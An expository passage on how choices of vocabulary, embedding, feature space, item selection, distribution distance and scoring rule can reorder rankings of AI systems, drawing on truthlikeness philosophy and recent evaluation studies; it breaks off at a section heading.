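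Peter Gärdenfors's proposal that properties are convex regions of a space of qualities might provide a test. A region is convex if anything between two of its members also belongs to it. On the cube of weather states, the hot states form a convex region, but the minnesotan states do not. "Hot, dry and windy" is not minnesotan, although it lies between two states that are, "hot, rainy and windy" and "cold, dry and windy". But on a cube drawn with the new terms, the minnesotan states are convex and the rainy ones are not. The test therefore helps only if something other than our choice of terms, such as evidence about perception, determines the space.

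Several vocabularies may also be equally natural. According to the encyclopedia, classical mechanics can take either mass and position or mass and momentum as basic. In the following example, two systems describe a moving object, whose momentum is its mass times its velocity.

| | Mass (kg) | Velocity (m/s) | Momentum (kg·m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| System E | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| System F | 2 | 2 | 4 |

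Both systems are off by 1 on velocity. F ranks higher if we compare them on mass and velocity, because it gets the mass right, but E ranks higher if we use velocity and momentum, because it gets the momentum right. Either pair determines the third quantity, and none of the three is artificial. We may be able to rule out "minnesotan" as unnatural, but we can't use naturalness to rank E and F.

### Whether the two vocabularies make the same claims

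Pavel Tichý and Graham Oddie deny that "cold, rainy and windy" makes the same claim as "cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan". On their view, both error counts can be correct because each applies to a different claim. Kit Fine has more recently defended a similar reply within a different theory of meaning.

In their argument, a possibility is a point in a space, partly defined by its relations to other points. The truth and A's answer are neighbours in the usual space because they differ on only one feature, but their counterparts in the new space differ on all three and are not neighbours. If both points were identical to their counterparts, the same pair would be both neighbours and not neighbours, so at least one of the two translations must fail.

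Someone who accepts the translations can reply that being neighbours is a feature of the description, not of the weather. Two maps can depict the same cities even if those cities lie side by side on one and at opposite edges of the other. The proof is valid only if the geometry belongs to the possibilities themselves, which Miller questions.

This reply also makes it hard to compare theories. Suppose two groups observe the same weather and interpret the evidence the same way, but use different terms. One group says it is cold, rainy and windy, and makes one error. The other says it is cold, not minnesotan and not arizonan, and makes three. The groups seem to agree completely, but the first counts as close to the truth and the second as far from it as possible. If neither vocabulary is better, there is no basis for choosing between these verdicts. The encyclopedia concludes that a realist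 who wants to avoid this result has to accept that some vocabularies really are better than others.

### Closeness for a purpose

Another reply is that closeness to the truth always depends on what someone wants to know. For a sailor, who cares about the wind, A and B are right and C is wrong. A farmer might instead have a crop that dies of drought in hot, dry weather, rots in cold, wet weather, and survives otherwise. The crop survives exactly when the weather is minnesotan, so a term that looks artificial describes exactly what the farmer needs to know. B and C correctly imply that the crop will live, and A wrongly implies that it will rot.

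A can be closer than C for the sailor and further away for the farmer without contradiction. But this gives up part of what Popper wanted, a way to say that science gets closer to the truth as such. That loss matters less to people who compare trained systems, since they usually have a use in mind.

### What a specification can settle

A specification can name the features that matter. If a contract requires correct forecasts of heat, rain and wind, A ranks above C, and a supplier cannot change this by reporting errors in minnesotan terms. The contract makes those features the target, so whoever writes it doesn't have to find out whether they are natural.

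A specification can rank partly wrong systems only if it also defines how to score partly correct outputs. For example, one specification might require a correct mass and velocity, and another a correct velocity and momentum. Both accept the same fully correct outputs, but they rank systems E and F in opposite orders.

Rewording instructions without changing their meaning can also alter a ranking in practice. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rephrases the instructions given to language models that grade other models' answers. It compares the resulting rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. When the judges graded the correctness of answers on the question-answering test SQuAD v2, the average τ was 0.18, and models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third.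 No ranks changed on MTBench, a dialogue test. Each ranking used only 100 examples, so a few changed verdicts could swap models with similar scores.

The ranking also depends on how the specification is divided into clauses. Suppose a chatbot's specification has three rules, about privacy, accuracy and tone. One system breaks only the accuracy rule and another only the privacy rule, so each follows two of the three. If the author splits the privacy rule into one rule about names and one about addresses, and the second system breaks both, it follows two rules out of four while the first follows three. Splitting the accuracy rule instead could put the second system ahead. The author can prevent this by giving each clause a weight and dividing that weight among the parts whenever a clause is split. If the specification has no weights, whoever calculates the score has to choose them.

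### Words and embeddings as vocabularies

Answers in ordinary language do not come with a list of features to compare, so some measures count the words or tokens (pieces of words) that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The drug is safe for children", the answer "The drug is not safe for children" contains all six of the reference's words. "Kids can take this medicine without risk" contains none of them, although it means much the same as the reference.

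Other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network assigns to texts. Suppose the reference has the embedding (0, 0) and two answers have (2, 0) and (0, 3). Their distances from the reference are 2 and 3, so the first answer is closer. Doubling the first number in every embedding loses no information, but it changes the distances to 4 and 3, so the second answer becomes closer.

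An embedding can also make all systems look equally good. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compares answers with references by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their embeddings. It reports that every model tested scored above 99% with embeddings from the network RoBERTa-large, although the answers shared little wording with the references. The same models scored between 50.9% and 53.4% on MoverScore, another measure of meaning. The 99% is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated answer would score.

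The choice of embedding can affect a ranking more than the distance formula does. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) ranks text generators using four distance formulas and five encoders, the networks that produce embeddings. With any one encoder, the four formulas gave nearly the same ranking (average correlation 0.970). Changing the encoder moved several generators substantially in the ranking.

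### One image generator in six feature spaces

Changing the representation used to compare images can reverse a ranking of image generators. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) further trained several copies of one image generator. Each copy learned to reduce the distance between its images and real training images, as measured by the features of a particular network. They then scored every copy in six such feature spaces, using 50,000 generated images each time. They divided each distance by the distance for real images outside the training set, so those images score 1 and lower scores are closer to the training images. The table compares the copy trained on features from Inception, an older image classifier, with the copy trained on features from SigLIP, a newer network that links images to text.

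| Feature space | Inception copy | SigLIP copy | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 0.48 | 4.60 | Inception copy |
| ConvNeXt | 1.26 | 2.69 | Inception copy |
| MAE | 8.51 | 9.09 | Inception copy |
| DINOv2 | 7.52 | 4.27 | SigLIP copy |
| CLIP | 21.07 | 10.84 | SigLIP copy |
| SigLIP | 26.02 | 3.61 | SigLIP copy |
| Average of the six | 10.81 | 5.85 | SigLIP copy |

Each copy wins in three spaces, including the one it was trained on. Yang and colleagues prefer the average to any single space, and judge that copies trained on newer features produce better-looking objects. But the spaces with the largest ratios influence the average most, and the SigLIP copy's lead comes mainly from its own space. Excluding the two spaces used in training shrinks that lead from 5.0 to 2.9, and most of what remains comes from CLIP, which also links images to text.

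FID, the standard score for image generators, uses only the Inception space. It ranks the Inception copy (0.81) ahead of the real images outside the training set (1.68). In the same study, 17 people compared images and cast 2,929 votes. They preferred the real images to those from even the strongest generator in the study, which is evidence against FID's ranking of generated images above real ones. The voters did not compare the Inception and SigLIP copies, so the votes don't show which of those is better.

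### Choosing which items to compare

Even with a fixed representation and distance formula, someone has to choose the items to compare. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied this with vowels, whose arrangement can be measured from recordings independently of the systems being compared. They tested whether vowels with similar resonance frequencies were also close together in 27 representations of speech, across 15 languages. Pre-trained speech and audio models had a median score of 0.90, simple features of the sound spectrum 0.85, and untrained networks 0.50. Readers can use these medians to judge whether a score is high.

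Three similarity measures ranked the 27 representations in much the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The correlations were lower, at 0.78 to 0.91, among the 16 trained and spectral representations, which are the ones researchers would usually want to compare.

The choice of vowels had a larger effect. In English, which has 28 vowel categories in this study, the gap between the pre-trained models and the spectral features differed by 0.146 on average between two random selections of five vowels, while the gap itself was only 0.0545. The rankings of the 16 representations had an average correlation of 0.31 between two selections of five vowels and 0.84 between two selections of fourteen.

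Merging the 28 categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03. Merging clauses in a specification could have a similar effect, because a system that cannot make a fine distinction would no longer lose points for missing it.

Changing the test texts can also reorder systems. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) alters the style, length or language of texts used to test embedding models. The average Kendall's τ between the original and new rankings was 0.555 for English and 0.761 for multilingual data. If there were no ties, about 22% of pairs of systems changed order for English and about 12% for multilingual data. Repeated runs of the same alteration produced rankings that were more similar to each other than to the original, so random variation was not the main cause of the reordering.

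### Rankings that survive a change of representation

Some rankings stay the same when the sentence encoder changes. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that replacing the encoder in its measure shifted the scores but not the order of the models. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) tested four encoders, each with five thresholds for counting two sentences as a match, and all 20 combinations ranked its five baseline systems in the same order. These encoders probably ignore many of the same differences, because developers build them all to place sentences with similar meanings close together. The five systems also form only ten pairs, which may have been easy to separate.

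In the image study, another copy of the generator was trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE features together. It was closer to the training images than the original generator in all six spaces, including the three that its training did not use. In CLIP's space, it scored 9.81 and the original scored 23.30, where lower is closer. Anyone who accepts these six spaces can rank the two generators without choosing one space over the others. Someone could still construct a seventh space that reverses the order, so the ranking also depends on having good reasons to exclude such a space.

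## Distances between probability distributions

The target for a survey question is a distribution of answers. If half of the people surveyed strongly agree with a statement and the other half agree, a model that imitates them should give each answer half the time, so no single reply is right or wrong. Researchers sample the model many times, read its probabilities directly or ask it to state percentages, and then compare the share it gives each answer with the share of people who chose that answer. The survey's options determine which outcomes to compare, but researchers still have to decide whether some options are closer together than others.

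### Four measures

In the formulas below, *P* is the target distribution, *Q* is the model's, and the sums run over the answer options *i*. Total variation adds up the differences between the shares and halves the result:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(*i*) − *Q*(*i*)|.

The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. It ranges from 0 to 1. If 5% of people choose an option that the model never gives, and the model adds that 5% to another option but is otherwise right, the total variation distance is 0.05.

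Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the shares as ratios:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*i*) × log₂(*P*(*i*) ÷ *Q*(*i*)).

Options with *P*(*i*) = 0 add nothing to the divergence, which is measured in bits. If the model never gives an answer that some people give, the divergence is infinite, even if very few people give it.

The direction of the comparison also affects which model ranks closer. Suppose 49.5% of people answer yes, 49.5% answer no and 1% are unsure. One model gives each answer a third of the time, and another answers yes 98% of the time and gives each other answer 1% of the time. By KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), the first model is closer, at 0.51 bits against 2.30, because the second almost never answers no. By KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), the second is closer, at 0.91 bits against 1.31, because the first is unsure far too often. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) use this asymmetry in *SimBench* to explain why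 chatbots give less varied answers than people do. Learning from text minimises KL(*P* ‖ *Q*), which penalises leaving out common answers, while later training on human preferences minimises KL(*Q* ‖ *P*), which allows a model to settle on one favoured answer.

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the infinities and the asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*):

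JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ × KL(*Q* ‖ *M*).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 with base-2 logarithms. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric, which is why *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) prefers it to Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking the square root preserves the order of two models on any one question but, like squaring scores, can change the order of their averages across questions.

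Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For *K* ordered options, each one step from the next, it is

W(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*ₚ(*i*) − *F*_q(*i*)|, summed over *i* = 1 to *K* − 1,

where *F*ₚ(*i*) and *F*_q(*i*) are the total shares that *P* and *Q* give to the first *i* options. Moving 5% of the answers costs 0.05 if they move one step and 0.15 if they move three.

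### A reversal on a four-point scale

Suppose the options are "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", and the human shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). System B gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) and System D gives (0.4, 0, 0.6, 0). These systems are unrelated to the B and D of the weather example.

| | System B | System D | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
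| Kullback–Leibler divergence, either direction | infinite | infinite | neither |
| Wasserstein distance | 1.0 | 0.7 | D |

B has less probability in the wrong place than D because its share of "strongly agree" is right. But half of B's answers have to move two steps, from "strongly disagree" to "agree", which gives a distance of 0.5 × 2 = 1. For D, 0.5 has to move one step, from "disagree" to "agree", and 0.1 has to move two steps, from "disagree" to "strongly agree", which gives a distance of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

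Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot separate the two systems because neither ever answers "agree", and each gives an answer that nobody in the survey gave.

### Why three of the measures ignore the order of the answers

If a researcher merges the four options into "agree" and "disagree", the target becomes (1, 0), B becomes (0.5, 0.5) and D becomes (0.4, 0.6). Total variation stays at 0.5 for B and 0.6 for D. Jensen–Shannon divergence falls to 0.31 and 0.40 respectively, and KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) falls from infinity to 1 bit for B and 1.32 bits for D.

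None of these values could have risen, because applying the same rule to the answers from both distributions never increases any of these three measures. This is the data-processing inequality. The rule may involve chance, but it must not depend on which distribution an answer came from. The proof is short for total variation when the rule merges options. Any set of merged answers corresponds to a set of original answers with the same probabilities, so merging cannot create a difference larger than the largest original one.

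Merging can still reverse a ranking, because it reduces some distances more than others. With the same target, a model that always strongly agrees is at a total variation distance of 0.5 from the target, and a model that gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0) is at 0.3. After merging, the first model's distance is 0 and the second's is still 0.3.

The inequality also explains why these measures do not depend on how far apart the answers are, and so cannot distinguish a small error from a large one. Reordering the options is a rule of this kind, and so is restoring the original order. Since neither step can raise the distance, the distance must be the same in any order.

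Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give a survey example. Every respondent answers "a great deal", one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". Exchanging the labels "a fair amount" and "not at all" turns each model into the other and leaves the target unchanged. Total variation is unaffected by relabeling, so it must place both models equally far from the target. Wasserstein distance places them at distances 1 and 3 on a four-point scale. It can do this only because it violates the data-processing inequality, since exchanging the labels raises the first model's distance from 1 to 3.

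### Where the distances between answers come from

Calculating a Wasserstein distance requires a distance between each pair of options. If every pair of different options is one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. The two measures therefore agree when there are only two options and they are one unit apart.

The ranking of B and D depends on the spacing. Suppose the gap between "disagree" and "strongly disagree" is *c* steps and the other two gaps are one step each. B's distance is then 0.5 + 0.5*c* and D's is still 0.7, so D is closer only if *c* is greater than 0.4. With equal spacing, *c* = 1 and D is closer, but a survey's wording rarely establishes that its steps are equal.

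Some options have no obvious position. Santurkar and colleagues numbered ordered answers from 1 upwards, left out refusals, and placed a final option such as "neither" at the average of the others. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the options of many multiple-choice questions are separate categories with no meaningful distance between them. For a question about religious affiliation, for example, any numbering would be arbitrary, so a measure that ignores order is better.

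Even on a properly ordered scale, Wasserstein distance can favour a model that gives only moderate answers. Suppose that on a four-point scale, half of the people strongly agree and half strongly disagree. One model gives only the two middle answers, in equal shares, and another strongly agrees 90% of the time and strongly disagrees 10% of the time. Their Wasserstein distances are 1.0 and 1.2, so the first model ranks closer even though nobody in the population gives either of its answers. Total variation distance ranks the second model closer, at 0.4 compared with 1 for the first.

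Models do produce such middling answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question on religiosity, answered on a scale from 1 to 10, where 37% of a group of middle-aged American men chose 10, the most common answer, while the model put 90% of its probability on 5. The study uses Wasserstein distance because the scale is ordered. The model is still wrong by this measure, but an answer of 5 can be off by at most five steps, whereas a model that always answered 1 could be off by nine.

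### How small samples distort a ranking

Suppose people choose four options equally often and a model matches them perfectly, so its true distance is 0. If a researcher samples the model 20 times, there is only about a 1% chance that each option comes up exactly five times. Any other result gives a positive distance, and no negative distances offset it. The estimated total variation therefore averages about 0.15 with 20 samples, 0.07 with 100 and 0.05 with 200. Averaging over many questions reduces the random variation in the estimate but not this bias.

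The bias differs between models, so it can change their ranking. A model that states its percentages directly has no sampling error, so with a true distance of 0.1 it would usually rank ahead of the perfect model sampled 20 times. A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling error either. The bias is strongest for models that are close to the target and give varied answers, which are often the ones a developer most wants to tell apart.

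Kullback–Leibler divergence is also hard to estimate when some answers are rare. An answer that a model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 samples. If it doesn't appear and anyone in the survey chose it, the estimate of KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) is infinite. Adding a small amount to every count avoids this, but the choice of amount can affect the ranking.

The human shares are also estimates. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured how much they vary by repeatedly splitting its human labels into two sets and comparing them. On the detailed labels, the average total variation between the two sets was 0.45. Four language models were 0.57 to 0.59 from the human labels, and a randomised baseline was 0.75. The distance between people is a better reference point for the models than 0, and they exceed it by 0.12 to 0.14. The models'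 distances differ by at most 0.02, which is small by comparison. On broader labels the models ranged from 0.33 to 0.42, and total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence ranked them in the same order.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* estimates this uncertainty by resampling the human answers with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating the distance each time. The middle 95% of the results form an interval around the score. This accounts for chance in who answered the survey, but it keeps the model's distribution fixed and does not remove the bias.

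Whether a significance test rejects a model depends on the sample size. Lindsay and Liu (2009), in *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World*, start from the premise that all statistical models are false, so a test will reject any of them if the sample is large enough. They propose measuring a model by the number of observations at which a test rejects it half the time, where a higher number means a better model. For the blood pressure of 1,239 women, a normal distribution scored 315 on one standard test, 220 on another and 240 on a third. The measure still depends on a choice of distance, because each test has one built in. Halving the model's distance from the true distribution makes the required sample about four times as large.

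### The first comparisons with surveys

Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. They read the models' probabilities for each option directly, which avoids sampling error on the model's side. For each question, they divided the Wasserstein distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

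Each of the 60 demographic groups studied was closer to the whole population than any of the models was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, was further from the population than the older davinci and typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer.

The models' ranking also depended on whose opinions were the target. The earlier text-davinci-001 was closer than text-davinci-003 to the opinions of very conservative Americans (0.697 against 0.661), but slightly further from those of very liberal Americans (0.708 against 0.711).

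Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model's answers to 2,556 international survey questions with people's answers, scoring similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It assigned a probability of 1.35% to choosing a strong economy over a good democracy, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose the economy. Durmus and colleagues tested only one model, so their scores rank countries by how close they are to it and don't show whether the choice of metric would change a ranking of models. They note that their method would work with other metrics. Many of the questions have ordered answers, and Jensen–Shannon distance ignores that order,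 but these questions also include "don't know", which has no natural place in it.

### Whether the metric changed the order of models

Researchers now often report more than one measure. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen–Shannon distance for the rest. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers public opinion in Asia, relies mainly on Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance, both of which ignore order. It also includes a score based on Wasserstein distance.

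Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. To score a model, they divided its total variation by the average for a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, subtracted the result from 1 and multiplied by 100. A perfect model scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80, and ten models scored below 0. Developers have since released much stronger systems, so these scores are of little use for judging current ones.

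As a check, they calculated Jensen–Shannon divergence for eight of the leading models. The two measures had a correlation of 0.92, which they take as evidence of a consistent ranking. Most of the order stayed the same, but GPT-4.1 fell from third to fifth.

| | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.209 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.216 | 0.069 |

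These differences are tiny, and the main scores of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 (34.55 and 34.52) were not significantly different. The check also doesn't test the order of the answers, because neither measure depends on it.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, provide the more informative comparison, between total variation and Wasserstein distance. They used 59 four-option questions on economic issues and seven target populations (the general public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants). For each question, they sampled each model 100 times in an interview format and used another language model to match each reply to an option. The table gives average distances for three base models, which have only learned to continue text, and for their versions further trained as assistants.

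| | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 |
| Olmo-3-32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo-3-7B, assistant | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, assistant | 0.427 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.458 | 0.703 |

Three of the 21 pairs change order between total variation and Wasserstein distance. Qwen's base model is closer than the larger Olmo base model on total variation and further away on Wasserstein distance, though both gaps are small. The other two reversals involve the uniform guess, which puts a quarter of its probability on each option, including those furthest from the common answers. Whether base models do better than this guess depends largely on the metric, since they beat it in 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation and in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance.

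Every base model was closer to all seven populations than its assistant version was, on both measures. Sampling bias is unlikely to explain this result, because the assistants gave more repetitive answers and the bias should have favoured them. Errors in sorting the replies are a more serious concern, since the sorting model agreed with a human on only 74% of a sample of 200. The data-processing inequality does not resolve this concern, because the survey respondents' answers did not go through the same sorting step.

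The clearest change in ranking comes from a measure that gives extra weight to rare answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with people who had answered a security survey. The models appeared to agree closely with people on Jensen–Shannon divergence, but a score based on chi-square divergence produced a "markedly different ranking". The models gave too much probability to rare options. In its usual form, chi-square divergence squares each difference in shares and divides it by the human share, so giving an option four percentage points too much adds 0.16 if 1% of people choose it, but only 0.0032 if half do.

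Combining measures still requires choosing their weights, which can change the ranking. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances with equal weights. If we divide the Wasserstein distances for Systems B and D by their maximum of 3 and then average in the same way, B scores 0.52 and D scores 0.49, so D is closer. B would be closer if Wasserstein distance had less than about 27% of the weight.

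### Sampled answers and stated percentages

How researchers obtain a model's distribution can matter more than how they measure its distance. Grief-Albert and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the percentage of people who would choose each option. The 32B Olmo assistant was further from the target than its base model when sampled (total variation of 0.427 against 0.274), but closer when asked for estimates (0.185 against 0.223). Qwen's two versions also reversed order, and Wasserstein distance gave the same result for both pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on the estimation task, was closest, at 0.142 on total variation.

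Hu and colleagues used stated percentages for assistant models and answer-letter probabilities for base models. When they used letter probabilities for the assistants too, every assistant they checked did worse, and many scored far below a uniform guess.

The mix of questions can also change how models rank. In 13 pairs of models, further training improved the match by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but made it worse where opinion was most divided. A base model could therefore rank above its assistant version on a survey with more divisive questions, even with the same metric and method of asking.

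A researcher who wants to forecast a poll can ask an assistant to state percentages, and the assistant may forecast well even if its own answers never vary. But simulating a thousand respondents requires sampled answers that vary as people's do.

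## Scoring degrees of belief

The target of a survey question is a distribution, but most factual questions have one true answer. A system can still spread its belief over several answers. Asked how many planets orbit the Sun, for example, it might give 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3. A scoring rule computes a number from these probabilities and the true answer. The number is usually a penalty, so lower is better, and a system that is certain of the true answer scores 0.

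### Three scoring rules

Suppose a question has *n* possible answers and a system gives answer *i* a degree of belief *p*(*i*). The Brier score squares the gap between each degree of belief and the truth, then adds up the results:

Brier = Σ (*p*(*i*) − *v*(*i*))²,

where *v*(*i*) is 1 for the true answer and 0 for every other answer.

The logarithmic score depends only on the belief in the true answer:

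Log = −ln *p*(true answer).

It grows without limit as that belief approaches 0.

The ranked probability score is for answers that have an order, such as numbers or exam grades:

RPS = Σ (*F*(*k*) − *V*(*k*))², summed over *k* = 1 to *n* − 1,

where *F*(*k*) is the total belief in the first *k* answers, and *V*(*k*) is 1 if the truth is among them and 0 if not.

Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, compares the rules on three colleagues who forecast whether a student will get an A, a B or a C. The student gets a C. (Douven also divides the Brier score by *n* and the ranked probability score by *n* − 1, which does not affect the order.)

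| | Belief in A, B, C | Brier | Log | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Emma | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Frank | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

All three give the true grade, a C, the same probability, so they tie on the log score. Frank does best on the Brier score because he spreads the rest of his belief evenly, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. David does best on the ranked probability score because most of his mistaken belief is in a B, the grade next to a C. If A, B and C were candidates in an election, they would have no natural order, and there would be no reason to rank David above Emma.

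### Why honest reports score best

A scoring rule is proper if a system can expect to score at least as well by reporting its actual degrees of belief as by reporting anything else. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

The proof for the Brier score is short when the question has only two answers. Suppose a system believes "yes" to degree *p* but reports *q*. The penalty on "yes" is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is yes and *q*² if it is no, so the system expects a penalty of

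*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (*q* − *p*)² is 0 only if *q* = *p*, so an honest report is the only optimal one. The penalty on "no" always equals the penalty on "yes", so including it doubles the score without changing the result.

Absolute error lacks this property. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*),

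which falls as *q* rises whenever *p* is greater than 1/2. A system that believes "yes" to degree 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if it says so and 0.30 if it claims to be certain. Anyone who trained a model on this score would be training it to be overconfident.

The log score is strictly proper because of its link to Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a system has beliefs *P* and reports *Q*, its expected log score is

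−Σ *P*(*i*) ln *Q*(*i*) = −Σ *P*(*i*) ln *P*(*i*) + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*),

with the divergence in natural logarithms. The report affects only the divergence, which is 0 if *Q* equals *P* and positive otherwise. The expected cost of misreporting is therefore exactly KL(*P* ‖ *Q*).

The ranked probability score adds up squared errors on a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the answer is at most 1, at most 2, and so on. An honest report minimises the expected penalty on each question, so it also minimises the expected total. Douven credits Epstein (1969) with the score and Murphy (1969) with the proof that it is strictly proper.

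### Nine planets and nine billion

Suppose one system is certain that there are 9 planets and another is certain that there are 9 billion. Both put no belief in the truth and full belief in a falsehood, so both get a Brier score of 2 and an infinite log score. Neither score satisfies proximity, the requirement that belief in a falsehood near the truth should score better than belief in one further away.

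In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie discusses a reply from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose Copernicus was as sure that the Earth's orbit is circular as Kepler was that it is elliptical. Both beliefs are strictly false, but Kepler's seems closer to the truth. Joyce suggests that Kepler would also have held more true beliefs, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons, so a score covering all their beliefs would favour him.

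Oddie shows that this fails if every statement counts equally, as we would expect from the ugly duckling theorem. Weather with two features, heat and rain, has four possible states, which give 15 statements that are not contradictions. If it is hot and rainy, a system certain that it is hot and dry is wrong about 8 of these statements, and so is a system certain that it is cold and dry, even though the first system is right about the heat.

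Unequal weights solve this part of the problem. If "hot", "rainy" and their negations each have a quarter of the weight, the penalty is 1/2 for certainty in "hot and dry" and 1 for certainty in "cold and dry". Oddie's theorem concerns systems that are less than certain.

### Oddie's theorem

Oddie assumes that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and that the scoring rule is proper. His other assumptions about the score are as follows:

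- **Truth-directedness:** the penalty on a statement falls as belief in it moves towards its truth value.
- **Symmetry:** believing a truth to degree *p* costs the same as believing a falsehood to degree 1 − *p*.
- **Boundedness:** the penalty on a single statement runs from 0, for being certain and right, to 1, for being certain and wrong.
- **Additivity:** the total penalty is a weighted sum of the penalties on individual statements, with no negative weights and some weight on statements other than tautologies.
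- **Admissible weights:** the weights may stay the same whatever the truth is, in which case statements with equivalent positions in the space of states, such as "hot" and "rainy", weigh the same. Alternatively, they may depend on the truth, in which case statements closer to it weigh more.

Proximity has two parts in his account. Weak proximity requires that if a system spreads its belief over several states, moving all of it to the one closest to the truth never makes the score worse. Substitution applies when all the belief in one state moves to another state that had none. The score must improve if the new state is closer to the truth and stay the same if it is equally close.

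The theorem does not assume extensionality, the principle that only truth values and strengths of belief matter. It covers weights that depend on closeness to the truth, so rejecting extensionality does not avoid the result.

The proof begins with *h*, the penalty for believing a statement to degree 1/2. By symmetry, *h* is the same whether the statement is true or false. If a system with this belief reported 0 instead, its expected penalty would be 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Propriety implies that *h* is at most 1/2, and Oddie shows that it cannot equal 1/2 without violating another premise. The penalty for half-belief is therefore less than half the penalty for a complete error. For the Brier score, *h* is 1/4.

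Now suppose it is hot and rainy. One system is certain that it is hot and dry, and another splits its belief equally between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". Each of these states differs from the actual weather in one respect, so weak proximity requires the certain system to score at least as well as the split one.

The two systems can differ only on the eight statements about which the two states disagree. These form four pairs, such as "hot" and "rainy", whose members trade places when heat and rain are swapped. The certain system is right about "hot" and completely wrong about "rainy", so its penalties are 0 and 1. The split system half-believes both, so its penalty is *h* on each, for a total of less than 1. Because the members of each pair have equal weight, the split system does better on any pair with nonzero weight. Weak proximity can therefore hold only if all eight statements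 have a weight of 0.

This conflicts with the remaining premises. If weights depend on the truth, "hot" should weigh more than "cold", but both now weigh 0. If weights are fixed, statements equivalent to these eight also weigh 0, and the only informative statements left are "it is hot exactly when it is rainy" and its negation. Certainty in "hot and dry" then scores worse than an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry", which again violates weak proximity because "hot and dry" is the closer state.

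With absolute error, *h* is exactly 1/2 and the certain and split systems tie, so this conflict does not arise. But absolute error is improper, so a system can sometimes improve its expected score by misreporting its degrees of belief. Propriety, which removes that incentive, also makes the penalty for splitting belief between two falsehoods smaller than the penalty for being certain of one.

### Testing the ranked probability score

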